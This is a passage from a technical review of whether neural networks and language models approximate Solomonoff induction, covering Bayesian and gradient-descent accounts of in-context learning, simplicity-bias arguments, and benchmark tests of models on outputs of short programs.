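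For coin tosses, the number of heads and the number of tosses are a sufficient summary because they contain everything relevant. Chlon and colleagues could read both almost perfectly from the internal activity of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. To test whether Qwen uses this information, they took the part of its activity that carried the counts on one sequence and inserted it into a run on another. This moved the difference between the model's scores for the two symbols 85 to 88 percent of the way to its value on the first sequence. Inserting random parts of the activity had almost no effect. Qwen therefore bases its forecasts on the counts, as a Bayesian predictor for coins would, but any simple method based on frequencies would also do this.

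### The gradient-descent account

A rival explanation is that a transformer runs a learning algorithm on the examples in its prompt. Von Oswald, Akyürek and their colleagues showed that suitable transformers can implement gradient-based learning, according to *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026).

The simplest case is a regression with one coefficient. Gradient descent starts with a coefficient of 0 and repeatedly changes it to reduce the squared error. If the example inputs are 1 and 2, their targets are 2 and 4, and the step size is 0.1, the first step gives a coefficient of 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1. For a new input of 3, the prediction is then 3 × 1 = 3. An attention layer without softmax can make the same calculation if the new input is the query, the old inputs are the keys and the old targets are the values. Further layers can carry out more steps, which raise the coefficient to 1.5, then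 1.75, and so on towards the correct value of 2.

The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts are often compatible, because the first describes the forecast and the second describes a way to compute it. For example, ridge regression gives the mean forecast of a Bayesian predictor with a bell-curve prior, and gradient descent can find the same answer. But in-context learning doesn't require gradient descent. *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning* (2025) constructs transformers that learn from examples without imitating any optimisation algorithm.

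The Bayesian and gradient descent accounts predict different results when the network has seen only a few tasks in training. A Bayesian predictor with a prior over those tasks does better on them than on new ones, but gradient descent that starts from zero has no information about them. The networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on up to 64 tasks fit the Bayesian account. So does the failure on unseen concepts in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, since a general learning algorithm should have learned something from 64 examples. With many training tasks, both accounts predict ridge regression.

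They also differ when the prompt contains only a few examples, because plain gradient descent produces a single best estimate, while a Bayesian predictor also spreads its forecast to allow for uncertainty about that estimate. Chlon and colleagues tested this with number sequences that followed a linear rule. After four examples, the forecasts of Qwen2.5 7B were closer to the full Bayesian forecast than to one based on a single least-squares estimate in 95 percent of cases. They were still 0.77 bits from the Bayesian forecast, compared with 1.43 bits from the least-squares one. As the number of examples grew, the two reference forecasts converged, so the comparison became less informative. The result is evidence against a bare point estimate, but a learning algorithm that also estimated its own uncertainty could produce it too.

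### From some hypotheses to all programs

Even perfectly matching a Bayesian predictor in these experiments would not amount to matching Solomonoff induction. The KT code is an exact Bayesian mixture over coins with every possible bias. After 500 repetitions of 01, it gives the next symbol a 50 percent chance of being 0, because its forecast depends only on the numbers of zeros and ones so far, which are equal. M gives 0 a probability close to 1.

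M is therefore not exchangeable, and a model that was exchangeable on every sequence could not approximate it well. On real coin tosses, M's forecasts converge to the coin's bias, so with enough data M would nearly pass the tests above. But on shorter sequences, a model might be sensitive to order because, like M, it gives some weight to patterns in the order. Changing the position numbers can't settle whether this is the reason, since a model also needs to know positions to recognise such patterns.

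Weaker forms of symmetry allow richer classes of hypotheses. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) describes a version in which a sequence's probability depends only on its first k symbols and on how often each symbol follows each block of k symbols. If the opening block keeps recurring, such a predictor is a Bayesian mixture over sources in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols. It can learn to continue 010101, but no fixed k is enough to predict the output of every short program.

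The prior that Wurgaft and colleagues use looks more like Solomonoff's, since it gives a strategy of complexity K a weight of 2^(−K^β). But β is a fitted constant, which fell as the networks became wider, while in M it must be exactly 1. If two strategies have complexities of 1,000 and 2,000 bits, the prior favours the simpler one by a factor of 2^1000 when β is 1, but only by about 2^13 when β is one half. The prior also covers only two strategies, which the researchers chose, and it describes what the network learns during training. Solomonoff induction instead assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the sequence at hand.

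## Arguments that networks weight hypotheses by program length

Some researchers argue that ordinary networks, which have never trained on random programs, already contain something like M.

M's guarantee comes from a lower bound on the weights: every hypothesis with a program of L bits gets a weight of at least 2^-L, so no simple hypothesis gets a negligible weight. Some of the arguments below establish only an upper bound, which is much easier to prove and means that complicated hypotheses get little weight.

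### Random weights and simple functions

Each setting of a network's weights makes it compute some function, and many settings can give the same function. Researchers call this correspondence the parameter-function map. If we pick the weights at random, a function's probability is the share of settings that produce it.

A single artificial neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them always output 0 and four always output 1. The remaining 11 each produce a different function, such as "both inputs are 1". So more than half of the settings produce the two simplest of the 16 possible functions of two inputs.

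Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied this map in larger networks. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), they found that the probabilities of different functions varied by orders of magnitude and fell roughly exponentially with complexity. Mingard and colleagues later found a similar pattern, and showed that pushing the random weights into a "chaotic" regime weakened the bias towards simple functions and made the networks generalise worse. Goldblum and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models also prefer low-complexity sequences, even when their weights are random. A model that tended to repeat itself would also prefer such sequences.

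There is a general reason to expect the ceiling. If random weights produce a function f with probability P(f), we can give f a code of about log2(1/P(f)) bits. Anyone who knows the architecture and the method of choosing weights can decode it. If that knowledge takes c bits to describe, then

K(f) ≤ log2(1/P(f)) + c, or equivalently P(f) ≤ 2^c × 2^-K(f)

Dingle, Camargo and Louis made an argument of this kind in 2018 for a broad class of input-output maps. It shows that complicated functions must be rare, but not that simple ones are common. For example, "not both inputs are 1" is about as simple as "both inputs are 1", yet none of the 27 settings above produces it.

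Nobody can compute K, so the work on the parameter-function map used substitutes such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, according to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Lempel-Ziv complexity is low for strings with many repeated pieces. Zenil and colleagues object that repetition, short periods and local patterns make a string easy for a dictionary-based compressor to shorten, but reveal little about the shortest programs that generate it. The binary digits of π, for example, have a short program but a high Lempel-Ziv complexity. A network could therefore be biased towards repetitive functions and still give almost no weight to many functions that M favours. Zenil and colleagues suggest comparing sequences that compress equally well but have generating programs of different lengths.

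The bias may also suit only some kinds of data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes work by Teney and colleagues, who trace the bias to the ReLU, a standard component that replaces negative numbers with zero. They argue that networks with ReLUs are nearly ideal for classifying images but inadequate for tables of data. Under a universal prior, a poor match to tables would add at most a fixed number of bits to the loss.

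### Random guessing and gradient descent

Even if random weights matched M perfectly, that would not establish what training does. The simplest way to learn from such a prior is to draw random weights repeatedly until a network fits all the training data. If a guess produces the true function with probability p, this takes at most 1/p guesses on average, so the procedure behaves like a choice among about 1/p functions. The amount of data it needs grows only with log(1/p). For p = 2^-20, a standard bound gives about 170 examples for an error rate below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. For p = 2^-40, the limit on the average number of guesses is about a million times larger, but the same bound gives only about 310 examples.

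In practice, nobody trains networks by guessing their weights at random. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that gradient descent nevertheless finds each function with roughly the same probability as random guessing would. Their argument needs strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks, and experiments on finite networks have given conflicting results. Peleg and Hein guessed weights until the networks fitted up to 32 examples, and these networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used more data and indirectly estimated how well a typical network that fits the data performs. They found that it did about as well as a trained network, or better.

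Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or +1, and trained them to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing from 30, 300 or 600 images. Guessing would take far too long with that many images, so they ran a random walk through the weight settings that steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy it had already visited often. They estimated how many settings have each combination from the amount of steering required.

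With 30 training images of digits, the typical network that fitted them classified 28.5 percent of new images correctly, compared with 58.7 percent for gradient descent on the same architecture. With 600, the figures were 75.0 and 88.5 percent. For images of clothing, the gap shrank from 27 points to 9. The architecture generally accounts for more of the result as the data grow, though there were exceptions, such as a deeper network whose gap on digits widened between 300 and 600 images. Gradient descent still improved accuracy in every case, so a prior estimated from random weights does not fully describe what these trained networks tend to learn. Modern language models are also far larger than these networks and, unlike them, have continuous weights.

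### Small weights and short programs

Classical learning theory proves that a learner restricted to a small class of models will generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* points out that the newer accounts instead describe individual models as simple, without a matching proof that models simple in this sense generalise. The guessing argument helps only if the true function is probable under random weights.

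Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, supplies a proof for one type of network. It is a looped transformer, which applies the same block over and over while its context grows, so it can run any program. Its weights are multiples of a fixed step δ. Musat measures their size by the sum of their p-th powers, ignoring signs, which for p = 2 is the sum of squares. For a computable function f, the smallest possible size satisfies

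minimum size / δ^p ≈ K(f) / log2 K(f)

and the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. If f has a complexity of a million bits, this comes to roughly 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size. Each weight's value holds only a few bits, but its position in a large matrix holds more, which is where the logarithm comes from.

The proof shows how to convert a network into a program and a program into a network. A list of the positions and values of the non-zero weights, together with a fixed simulator, is a program for f. A small set of weights can store any program as a pattern of zeros and non-zeros, which the looped network can read out and run. The result leads to a bound on errors. If a network has a description of 10,000 bits and fits a million training examples perfectly, its error rate on new examples from the same source is almost certainly below about 1 percent.

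Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Musat shows that the network that minimizes log loss plus a well-chosen penalty on weight size compresses the data nearly as well as the best single program, counting both the program's length and its log loss. M instead averages over all programs. In the toy case from the first section, after 010101, the best single program gives 0 a probability of 1, while the mixture gives it 16/17.

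This result comes closer to a link with program length than any of the simplicity-bias experiments, but it concerns the global optimum, which training isn't guaranteed to find. Most transformers also aren't looped. For networks without loops, Musat cites a related result by Jacot (2025) that ties weight size to circuit size rather than program length. A short program that loops a million times may need an enormous circuit.

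The link also does not extend to random weights, at least in the cases Musat could settle. Suppose we choose each weight independently and let the network grow without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights stays finite, almost every network prints nothing. If it goes to infinity, the chance of getting a network with small weights goes to zero. Musat leaves open whether the large random networks in the second case still favour short programs in some other way.

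### From the volume of weights to the length of programs

Singular learning theory studies Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. It usually assumes that training and test inputs come independently from the same distribution. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) tries to connect the theory to Solomonoff induction, which doesn't need that assumption.

The argument starts with a learner that sees inputs one at a time and predicts a label, 0 or 1, for each. Its hypotheses are all programs of exactly T bits, each with the same prior weight, 2^-T. This uniform prior still favors predictors that need fewer bits. Suppose T is 100 and some predictor needs only 60 bits. The machine never reads the other 40, so 2^40 of the programs behave identically, and together they have a weight of 2^-60, the same weight a 60-bit program has in M.

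Next, Bushnaq limits the programs' memory and running time so that the learner is computable. The dominance bound then applies only to programs within those limits. If one such program is 60 bits long and predicts the labels with a total loss of 500 bits, the mixture's total loss is at most 560 bits. Changing the reference machine still adds a constant to the bound, provided the new machine has somewhat more time and memory.

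Then Bushnaq replaces programs with network weights. The prior is uniform over a box of possible weights, and the learner updates on the labels by Bayes' rule. Pick any setting w* and a tolerance ε. Let C(w*, ε) be the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of the box whose settings agree with w* to within ε bits on every possible input. Over N labels, the learner's expected loss is then at most

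C(w*, ε) + Nε + the expected loss of w*

Suppose 100 weights must each lie within a particular 1/1,024 of their range, while all the others can take any value. The fraction of weight settings that meet these conditions is 2^-1000, so C is 1,000 bits. The unconstrained weights add nothing to C, just as unread bits add nothing to a program's length. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 labels, the learner's total loss is at most 1,100 bits more than that of w*.

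The bound holds no matter how the inputs are generated, even if they change completely after training. But this requires counting only the settings that agree with w* on all inputs, whereas singular learning theory requires only a small average error on the training distribution.

So far this is a theorem about volumes of weights. Turning it into a claim about programs requires two further statements, which Bushnaq presents as conjectures. The first is that a mixture over programs predicts nearly as well as Bayesian learning on a network, which is plausible because a program can simulate a network. The second is that Bayesian learning on a network predicts nearly as well as any program within the limits, apart from the program's length and a constant. This is the lower bound on hypotheses' weights that M's guarantee needs, and Bushnaq considers it likely false for arbitrary architectures.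 A family of polynomials fits the definition of a network used here, and there is no reason to think that random polynomials resemble random programs.

Networks that can imitate a universal machine, such as recurrent networks or transformers that write out intermediate steps, may weight hypotheses by program length. Bushnaq has tried to prove this for such transformers. The proof is difficult because the weights a program doesn't use must not disturb the computation, whatever values they take. In the attempts so far, each bit of program takes more than one bit of weight space. If it took two, a 100-bit program would get a prior weight of 2^-200, and the guarantee relative to that program would be 200 bits plus the constant.

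Another difficulty is that, with continuous weights, the tolerance ε has to shrink as N grows to keep Nε small. In singular learning theory, the volume term for ε = 1/N grows like λ log2 N, where the learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume shrinks. With λ = 50, the term would be about 1,000 bits for a million examples, and each doubling of the data would add 50 more. M's penalty for a given program does not grow with N. Whether C(w*, ε) behaves in the same way is an open question.

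These arguments concern Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the network's weights. Gradient descent instead follows the local slope of the loss from one starting point. It can miss a function that a short program computes, such as whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s, because the slope gives almost no information about which bits are in the subset. An exact Bayesian learner would not have this problem. Even a proof of the conjecture would therefore not establish the result for networks trained by gradient descent.

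### Running programs and weighting them

Young and Witbrock base their argument on the ability of neural networks to emulate Turing machines. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1992 that recurrent networks can emulate any Turing machine, and one of their constructions uses 1,058 neurons to emulate a universal machine. Other researchers have since shown how transformers can do the same. Young and Witbrock suggest that one could build a network for each machine and average the networks' weights, giving more influence to the more probable machines.

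Averaging weights, however, is different from averaging forecasts. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged whether a and b are both 1 or both −1. Averaging these two settings makes a and b both 0, so the network always returns 0. Young and Witbrock themselves raise the related problem that the emulated machines would all have to keep track of their states in the same neurons.

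Young and Witbrock also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis as evidence. Large networks with random weights seem to contain small subnetworks that, if trained alone, perform about as well as the full network does after training. Young and Witbrock take this to mean that a random network contains something close to every program, and that training strengthens the relevant ones much as Solomonoff induction shifts weight to the programs that fit the data. But the subnetworks still need training, and researchers look for them in networks that can already learn the task. This falls well short of showing that a random network contains nearly every program, and the hypothesis implies nothing about whether a program of length L gets a weight of 2^-L.

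Young and Witbrock cite evidence against their own view. Grau-Moya and colleagues' transformers failed on long sequences, though Young and Witbrock suspect the positional encoding was the cause. In an earlier study by Delétang and colleagues, transformers generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed number of states and worse on tasks that need more memory. Delétang and colleagues speculated that small errors left by gradient descent accumulate. Finally, many of the constructions for Turing machines store an unlimited tape in the digits of a single number, which requires unlimited precision.

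Given these findings, Young and Witbrock propose several weaker hypotheses. A transformer might be a Solomonoff inductor with limited memory, or a mixture over simple machines with a few more powerful ones added. Gradient descent might also find simple machines faster and so give them extra weight. This extra weighting would depart from M even if the network could run every program, because a simple kind of machine isn't the same as a short program. A finite-state machine that stores a long list of exceptions can need a long program, while a very short program can need an unlimited tape.

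### A trained model as a family of programs

Wan and Mei instead build the programs explicitly, from a trained language model and a string x. Arithmetic coding with the model's predictions compresses x into a string e(x), whose length is roughly the model's log loss on x. Each program contains the model, e(x), the number of tokens to decode, and a seed s for a random-number generator. The program decompresses x, then uses s to sample more text from the model. Different seeds give different continuations, but every output begins with x.

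Wan and Mei then build the model into the reference machine, so that its weights no longer count towards the length of the program. They add the weights of the remaining programs:

M̄(x) = the sum over all seeds s of 2^-length(program for x and s)

M(x) sums over all programs whose output begins with x, and M̄(x) sums over only some of them, so M̄(x) ≤ M(x). If the model's loss on x falls, e(x) gets shorter and M̄(x) rises toward M(x). In this sense, the argument goes, training approximates the universal prior.

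For forecasts, they compare M̄ before and after adding a token, and find that the ratio is close to

t² / (4(t + 1)²) × the model's probability for that token

where t is the number of tokens so far. The factor in front is the same for every token, so it disappears when the probabilities are normalised. (The 4 comes from allowing two spare bits for each token. Arithmetic coding needs only about two for the whole string.) M̄ therefore makes the same forecasts as the language model, which is no surprise, since the model generated all its programs. The forecasts resemble M's only if M̄ itself is close to M.

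The construction also works for predictors that are clearly not universal. For example, if a predictor always gives 0 and 1 equal probability and x is 500 repetitions of 01, the compressed string is 1,000 bits long, and with the other parts of the program M̄(x) is about 2^-1039. On a machine where "repeat 01" takes 6 bits, M(x) is at least 2^-6. M̄ is a valid lower bound on M and would rise if the predictor improved, but it gives 0 and 1 each a 50 percent chance of being the next symbol.

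Building the model into the machine makes the bound look better than it is. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits to write out. On a machine without the model, this length would reduce the weight of every program in the family by a factor of 2^112,000,000,000, unless someone found a shorter description of the model. The theory allows any universal machine, including one with the model built in, but each new set of weights then defines a new machine and a new M. As training lowers the loss, the M that M̄ is meant to approximate therefore changes too.

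Wan and Mei also tested choosing the examples in a prompt by how confident the model was in the correct answer, on tasks that involved classifying text messages, emotions and news stories. Low-confidence examples helped more than high-confidence ones, especially for smaller models. They connect this result to the convergence of Solomonoff induction, but almost any theory of learning would predict that surprising examples help more.

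### What log loss leaves open

Zenil and colleagues accept the inequality M̄(x) ≤ M(x) but deny that it shows convergence. A lower bound can keep rising throughout training while most of M's weight remains in programs outside the family. In the toy case, M(010101) is 17/1024. A family containing only the 10-bit program would give a lower bound of 1/1024 and predict a 1 with certainty, while M gives 0 a probability of 16/17. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that M̄(x) is already close to M(x), which is nearly everything that needed proof.

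Their more general objection is that log loss only fits a model to whatever distribution people supply. If a corpus is 10 percent computer code and developers repeat the code until it makes up half of the training data, the ideal model predicts code half the time. That proportion comes from the developers' choice, not from the loss. More computing power brings a model closer to the best fit for the same data, and a bigger architecture widens the choice of models, but neither makes the loss favour short programs.

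The experiments with random programs are a good test of this objection because the distribution they supply is nearly universal. The ideal predictor is then close to M, even though the loss is the same as for ordinary text, so the lack of a program-length term in the loss doesn't show that the resulting predictor lacks the weighting. Zenil and colleagues discuss this case and fairly credit the generator of the data. Their argument refutes the claim that minimising log loss is enough to produce Solomonoff induction, but not the claim that a model trained on suitable data approximates it, and they say that a transformer could learn such a procedure.

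The calculation also doesn't rule out a simplicity bias, because it assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. With a finite sample, a large network can fit the training data in many ways that disagree about new text, and the architecture and training method determine which one it learns. They might favour short programs, but only measurements can show whether they do. When Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of language models on the outputs of short programs, none stayed within the loss bound the researchers had set for a program-weighted mixture.

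### Learning from a dataset

A language model learns from millions of separate documents before it sees a prompt, while Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence. Wan and Mei deal with this difference by building the trained model into the reference machine. Young instead proposes Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction, an ideal method in which the data determine the reference machine.

It starts with a prior over reference machines, known as a hyperprior because each machine already defines a prior over sequences. Let H(U) be the weight of machine U, and M_U the universal prior that U defines. The probability of a sequence x is

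P(x) = sum over U of H(U) × M_U(x)

After seeing a dataset of documents, the method multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that the machine gave to each document, then uses the new weights to predict the next document. Suppose two machines start with equal weights, and each document in the dataset is 8 times as probable on machine A as on machine B. After three documents the odds in favour of A are 512 to 1, and after ten they are over a billion to 1. From then on, the method predicts new documents almost exactly as Solomonoff induction on A would. Training amounts to picking a reference machine on which documents like those in the dataset have short programs, and reading a prompt is ordinary Solomonoff induction on that machine.

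Within each machine the documents are independent, so their order makes no difference. Young justifies this with de Finetti's theorem, applied to whole documents instead of coin tosses. Young also assumes that if a predictor that ignores the documents' order is computable in the relevant sense, its mixture over sources is too. Other researchers have proved this assumption for sequences of real numbers but not yet for strings.

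One might expect the extra level to give a more powerful predictor. Young proves that for a single sequence it gives exactly the same class of predictors as before. In one direction, a mixture of universal mixtures is itself a mixture over all the basic hypotheses, so we can flatten the two levels into one. For the other direction, take any Solomonoff prior ξ and any hierarchical one, c. Since ξ is a mixture over everything that can be approximated from below, c is one of its components. Remove a small part δ of c's weight and rescale the rest, and the result ξ′ is still a universal mixture. Then

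ξ = (1 − δ) ξ′ + δ c

which makes ξ a hierarchical mixture as well. The proof shows that the required weights exist but gives no general way to find them. It also shows that including machines that aren't universal leaves the class unchanged. That is convenient, because no procedure can decide in general which machines are universal.

The gain comes with datasets. If a machine U generated the documents, then

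total regret on the whole dataset < log2(1/H(U))

no matter how many documents there are. With H(U) = 2^-1000, the method loses less than 1,000 bits more than U in total, or under a thousandth of a bit per document for a million documents. This is dominance again, with whole documents in the place of symbols and machines in the place of programs.

The bound requires one source that produces each document independently. Text from the internet fits this only loosely, because people copy, quote and answer one another. The method is also as uncomputable as M, and Young offers it as an upper limit on what trained models can achieve. Young also identifies a weakness the method shares with M. It treats every program separately, while a practical learner would reuse parts of one program in another.

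Young cites a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that the distinction matters in practice. Developers often pack several documents into one training sequence, and the study found that models did better when attention could not cross document boundaries. Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction keeps documents apart in the same way. A simpler explanation is that an unrelated document in the context is mostly a distraction, which would be true for any learner.

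## Language models tested on the outputs of short programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks on program outputs before testing them. Language models haven't been trained for this task, so if they predict these outputs well, the ability must come from ordinary pretraining on text.

### GPT-2 on random programs

*LLM in-context learning as (approximating) Solomonoff induction* (Wyeth, 2025) reports a small test of this kind on GPT-2 models of several sizes. Wyeth had co-written a paper that describes in-context learning as approximate Solomonoff induction, but had seen no convincing evidence for the idea. The test was an attempt to refute it, since the idea would have looked baseless if GPT-2 had done badly.

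Wyeth gave the models 10,000 sequences of 0s and 1s, as comma-separated digits, from a version of Grau-Moya and colleagues' program sampler. Wyeth used only the models' probabilities for 0 and 1, rescaled to sum to one. For comparison, Wyeth trained a transformer on the sampler's outputs for 52,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training. The baselines were Markov-type models, which predict from the last few symbols using statistics from 10,000 other sequences.

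The specialised transformer had the lowest average loss, but not by much. All the transformers easily beat the Markov-type models, which hardly improved with a longer context. Larger GPT-2 models did not consistently beat smaller ones. The larger models seemed slightly better on long sequences, which led Wyeth to suggest that they may be better at the task but slower to recognise it.

Wyeth did the project in a week and calls the analysis a little rushed. The specialised transformer is a weak point of comparison because it was trained only briefly and predicted badly late in the sequences. Few sequences were that long, so the totals mostly reflect the early symbols.

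The baselines are also easy to beat. Statistics pooled from thousands of other sequences are little help in finding the pattern in the current one. Most random programs print repetitive output, so a model could do well just by finding the last time the recent symbols occurred and copying what came next. A context-tree weighting predictor that started afresh on each sequence would have been a better control because, like GPT-2, it learns from the current sequence. Wyeth concludes that GPT-2 may be approximating Solomonoff induction or may "do something else" that happens to work on these data.

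One reply to the post argued that good scores would mainly show how expressive a model's internal language for patterns is. The reply applies the previous section's argument about random weights to in-context learning. Like that argument, it depends on simple patterns occupying exponentially more of the space that the model searches, which nobody has shown.

The discussion also covered whether pretraining amounts to choosing a reference machine. Wyeth expected a language model to resemble, at least, a universal prior already updated on some background information. That may differ from switching machines, because background information can rule out a program completely, while every universal machine gives every program some weight.

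### A class of programs small enough to list

Zenil and colleagues replaced the set of all programs with a list of 177,591 so that they could compute the mixture exactly. Each program prints an endless sequence of the digits 0, 1 and 2. It repeats one digit, repeats a block of two to five digits, or computes each digit from the previous one or two by a fixed rule.

A program's length depends on what it has to specify. Naming one of three digits takes log2 3, or 1.585 bits. A further 2 or 3 bits identify the kind of program, and a repeating block of L digits needs another log2 L bits to state its length. A constant takes 1.585 + 2 = 3.58 bits. A rule based on the last two digits needs two starting digits and an output for each of the nine possible pairs, which comes to 11 × 1.585 + 3 = 20.43 bits.

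| Kind of program | Number | Bits per program | Share of total weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant | 3 | 3.58 | 30% |
| Repeating block of 2 to 5 digits | 360 | 6.17–12.25 | 39% |
| Rule using the last digit | 81 | 9.34 | 15% |
| Rule using the last two digits | 177,147 | 20.43 | 15% |

As in Solomonoff induction, a program of L bits has a weight proportional to 2^-L. Each constant has more than 100,000 times the weight of each two-digit rule, but the two-digit rules are so numerous that together they make up 15 percent of the total weight.

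### The bounded-regret test

The test compares language models with the KT code, which predicts from digit counts alone. The researchers built a reference mixture that includes the KT code with a weight of 0.10. By dominance, the mixture's total log loss can exceed the KT code's by at most log2 10, or 3.32 bits. The largest excess measured was 3.316 bits. An excess this close to the limit is expected on random digits, because they soon rule out every program on the list and leave only the KT code in the mixture.

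Zenil and colleagues then measured 26 versions of language models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights. After 24 digits, every model exceeded the limit on its worst sequence. The best model used 4.5 more bits than the KT code, the median model 36.5 more and the worst 128 more.

Over 256 digits, the largest excess leveled off for the three models nearest the limit. From digit 96 onward, it stayed between 6.7 and 8.3 bits for a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights, between 7.2 and 7.7 for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion, and between 12.0 and 13.1 for a Ministral model with 14 billion. For three other models, the excess grew by roughly 20 to 50 percent each time the sequence doubled in length.

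### What the test excludes

A mixture that gave the KT code a weight of 2^-7 could trail it by 7 bits, and a weight of 2^-13 would allow a gap of 13 bits. The three models that settled therefore behaved like such mixtures. Their results exclude a weight of 0.10, which the researchers chose, but not smaller weights. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still dominate the KT code with a larger constant.

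Solomonoff induction itself might fail the 3.32-bit test. The KT code is computable, so M includes it, but with a weight that depends on the length of its program. If that program takes 40 bits on the reference machine, M is guaranteed only to stay within 40 bits of the KT code. The median model trailed the KT code by less than that after 24 digits.

The limit also doesn't depend on program length. It would still be 3.32 bits if the reference mixture gave all 177,591 programs equal weight and kept the KT code's weight at 0.10. The test therefore measures whether a model avoids falling far behind one simple predictor. Solomonoff induction must have this property, but many other predictors have it too.

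The three models whose excess over the KT code kept growing are the better evidence against a universal mixture, because a mixture that gives the KT code a fixed positive weight has a bounded excess. A run of 256 digits can't show that the growth continues, however. The excess also grew more slowly than the sequence, so the excess per digit was falling.

The researchers also trained a small neural network on sequences from their list. On its worst sequence, it did 112.4 bits worse than the KT code and was still losing 5.1 bits per digit. They present this as a failure of training on log loss, but the ideal network for such data would do even worse on a sequence outside the list. It would match the mixture over the listed programs, which gives probability zero to any digit that isn't printed next by at least one program matching the sequence so far. The reference mixture avoids this because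 the researchers added the KT code to it by hand.

A further test checked whether any weighted mixture of the 177,591 programs could produce each model's forecasts. In 80 of 91 sets of measurements, no mixture could, and the other 11 were too noisy to tell. Every model gave some probability to continuations that no listed program produces. M would also fail this test, because it includes all the programs that the list leaves out, such as one that repeats a block of six digits.

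### Digit format, size and post-training

The models had to predict digits with nothing between them, which is an unusual kind of text. The researchers kept only the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 and rescaled them to sum to 1. For one model, this discarded as much as 83 percent of the probability. If a model gives 0 a probability of 0.15, 1 and 2 only 0.01 each, and all other tokens a total of 0.83, rescaling raises the probability of 0 to 88 percent. The three models that settled were among those that put the most probability on other tokens, so their good results may partly reflect the format.

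Formatting had a clear effect on another measure, how fast a model's higher losses rise with the length of the program behind the sequence. A score of 0 matches the length-weighted mixture, and 1 matches the KT code. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score fell from 1.42 for the smallest model to 0.08 for the largest, as if larger models were more sensitive to program length. In the Gemma 4 family, it rose from 0.70 to 1.63. Putting a space after each digit removed most of the Qwen trend and moved one Gemma model's score from 2.47 to −1.74. Zenil and colleagues rightly conclude that they found no effect of model size in either direction.

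Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or a reasoning model, made little difference. The base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Ministral 14B scored 0.06, 0.07 and 0.11 on the same scale, and the three versions of Qwen3 30B scored 0.14, 0.20 and 0.20. After 24 digits, all six were 5 to 8 bits worse than the KT code. The comparison covers only two model families and one digit format, and the base models were converted with different software, which could hide a real effect.

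### Comparison with an exact forecast

Grau-Moya and colleagues sampled their programs and had only a loose bound on the ideal loss. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, replaced that bound with an exact target. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a small relative of BrainPhoque and computed the Bayesian mixture that favours short programs.

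In one task, a language model sees the inputs and outputs of a hidden program and predicts its output for a new input. In the other, it predicts a program's output one symbol at a time, where each symbol is 0, 1 or an end marker. After eight examples of the first task, the models were right 62 percent of the time on average and 92 percent at best. The exact mixture was always right from the fifth example on.

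To compare probabilities as well as answers, the researchers used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical forecasts and 1 bit for forecasts with no possible outcomes in common. Their baseline was a predictor that gives 0, 1 and the end marker equal probability at every step. 45 of 46 models produced forecasts further from the exact mixture than the baseline's.

The exact mixture did poorly on the symbol-by-symbol task because Ozelim and Zenil had balanced the outputs by length and complexity, which made short, simple outputs much rarer than the mixture predicted. Its loss was 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for guessing evenly among the symbols, and 39 of 80 model runs beat the mixture.

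The end marker accounted for 89 percent of the divergence. No test output had fewer than three bits, yet after two bits the mixture gave the end marker an average probability of 0.82. The models were also wrong about the end marker, with the typical model giving it a probability of 0.44 before the first bit. When the researchers scored only the choice between 0 and 1, 69 of 80 runs were still further from the mixture than assigning 0 and 1 equal probability would have been. The average divergence was 0.121 bits for the runs and 0.057 for equal probabilities.

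The prompt mentioned a fixed program but didn't describe the machine or the weights. A different reference machine would have given a different target, and for outputs of at most eight bits the choice of machine can matter more than the data. Distance from this mixture is therefore a poor measure of distance from Solomonoff induction in general.

Ozelim and Zenil also offer a test that doesn't depend on the machine, since dominance limits any mixture's total loss on the output of a program it includes. The language models lost more than 10 bits on 87 percent of the sequences. But the exact mixture, at 2.65 bits per symbol, lost about 17 bits on an average sequence, so a loss above 10 bits doesn't indicate a departure from program weighting. The models lost more than 20 bits on 39 percent of the sequences, which is harder to reconcile with program weighting because even guessing would lose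 at most 14.3. Much of this loss again came from the end marker. When only the choice between 0 and 1 is counted, the models lost more than 20 bits on 8 percent of the sequences.

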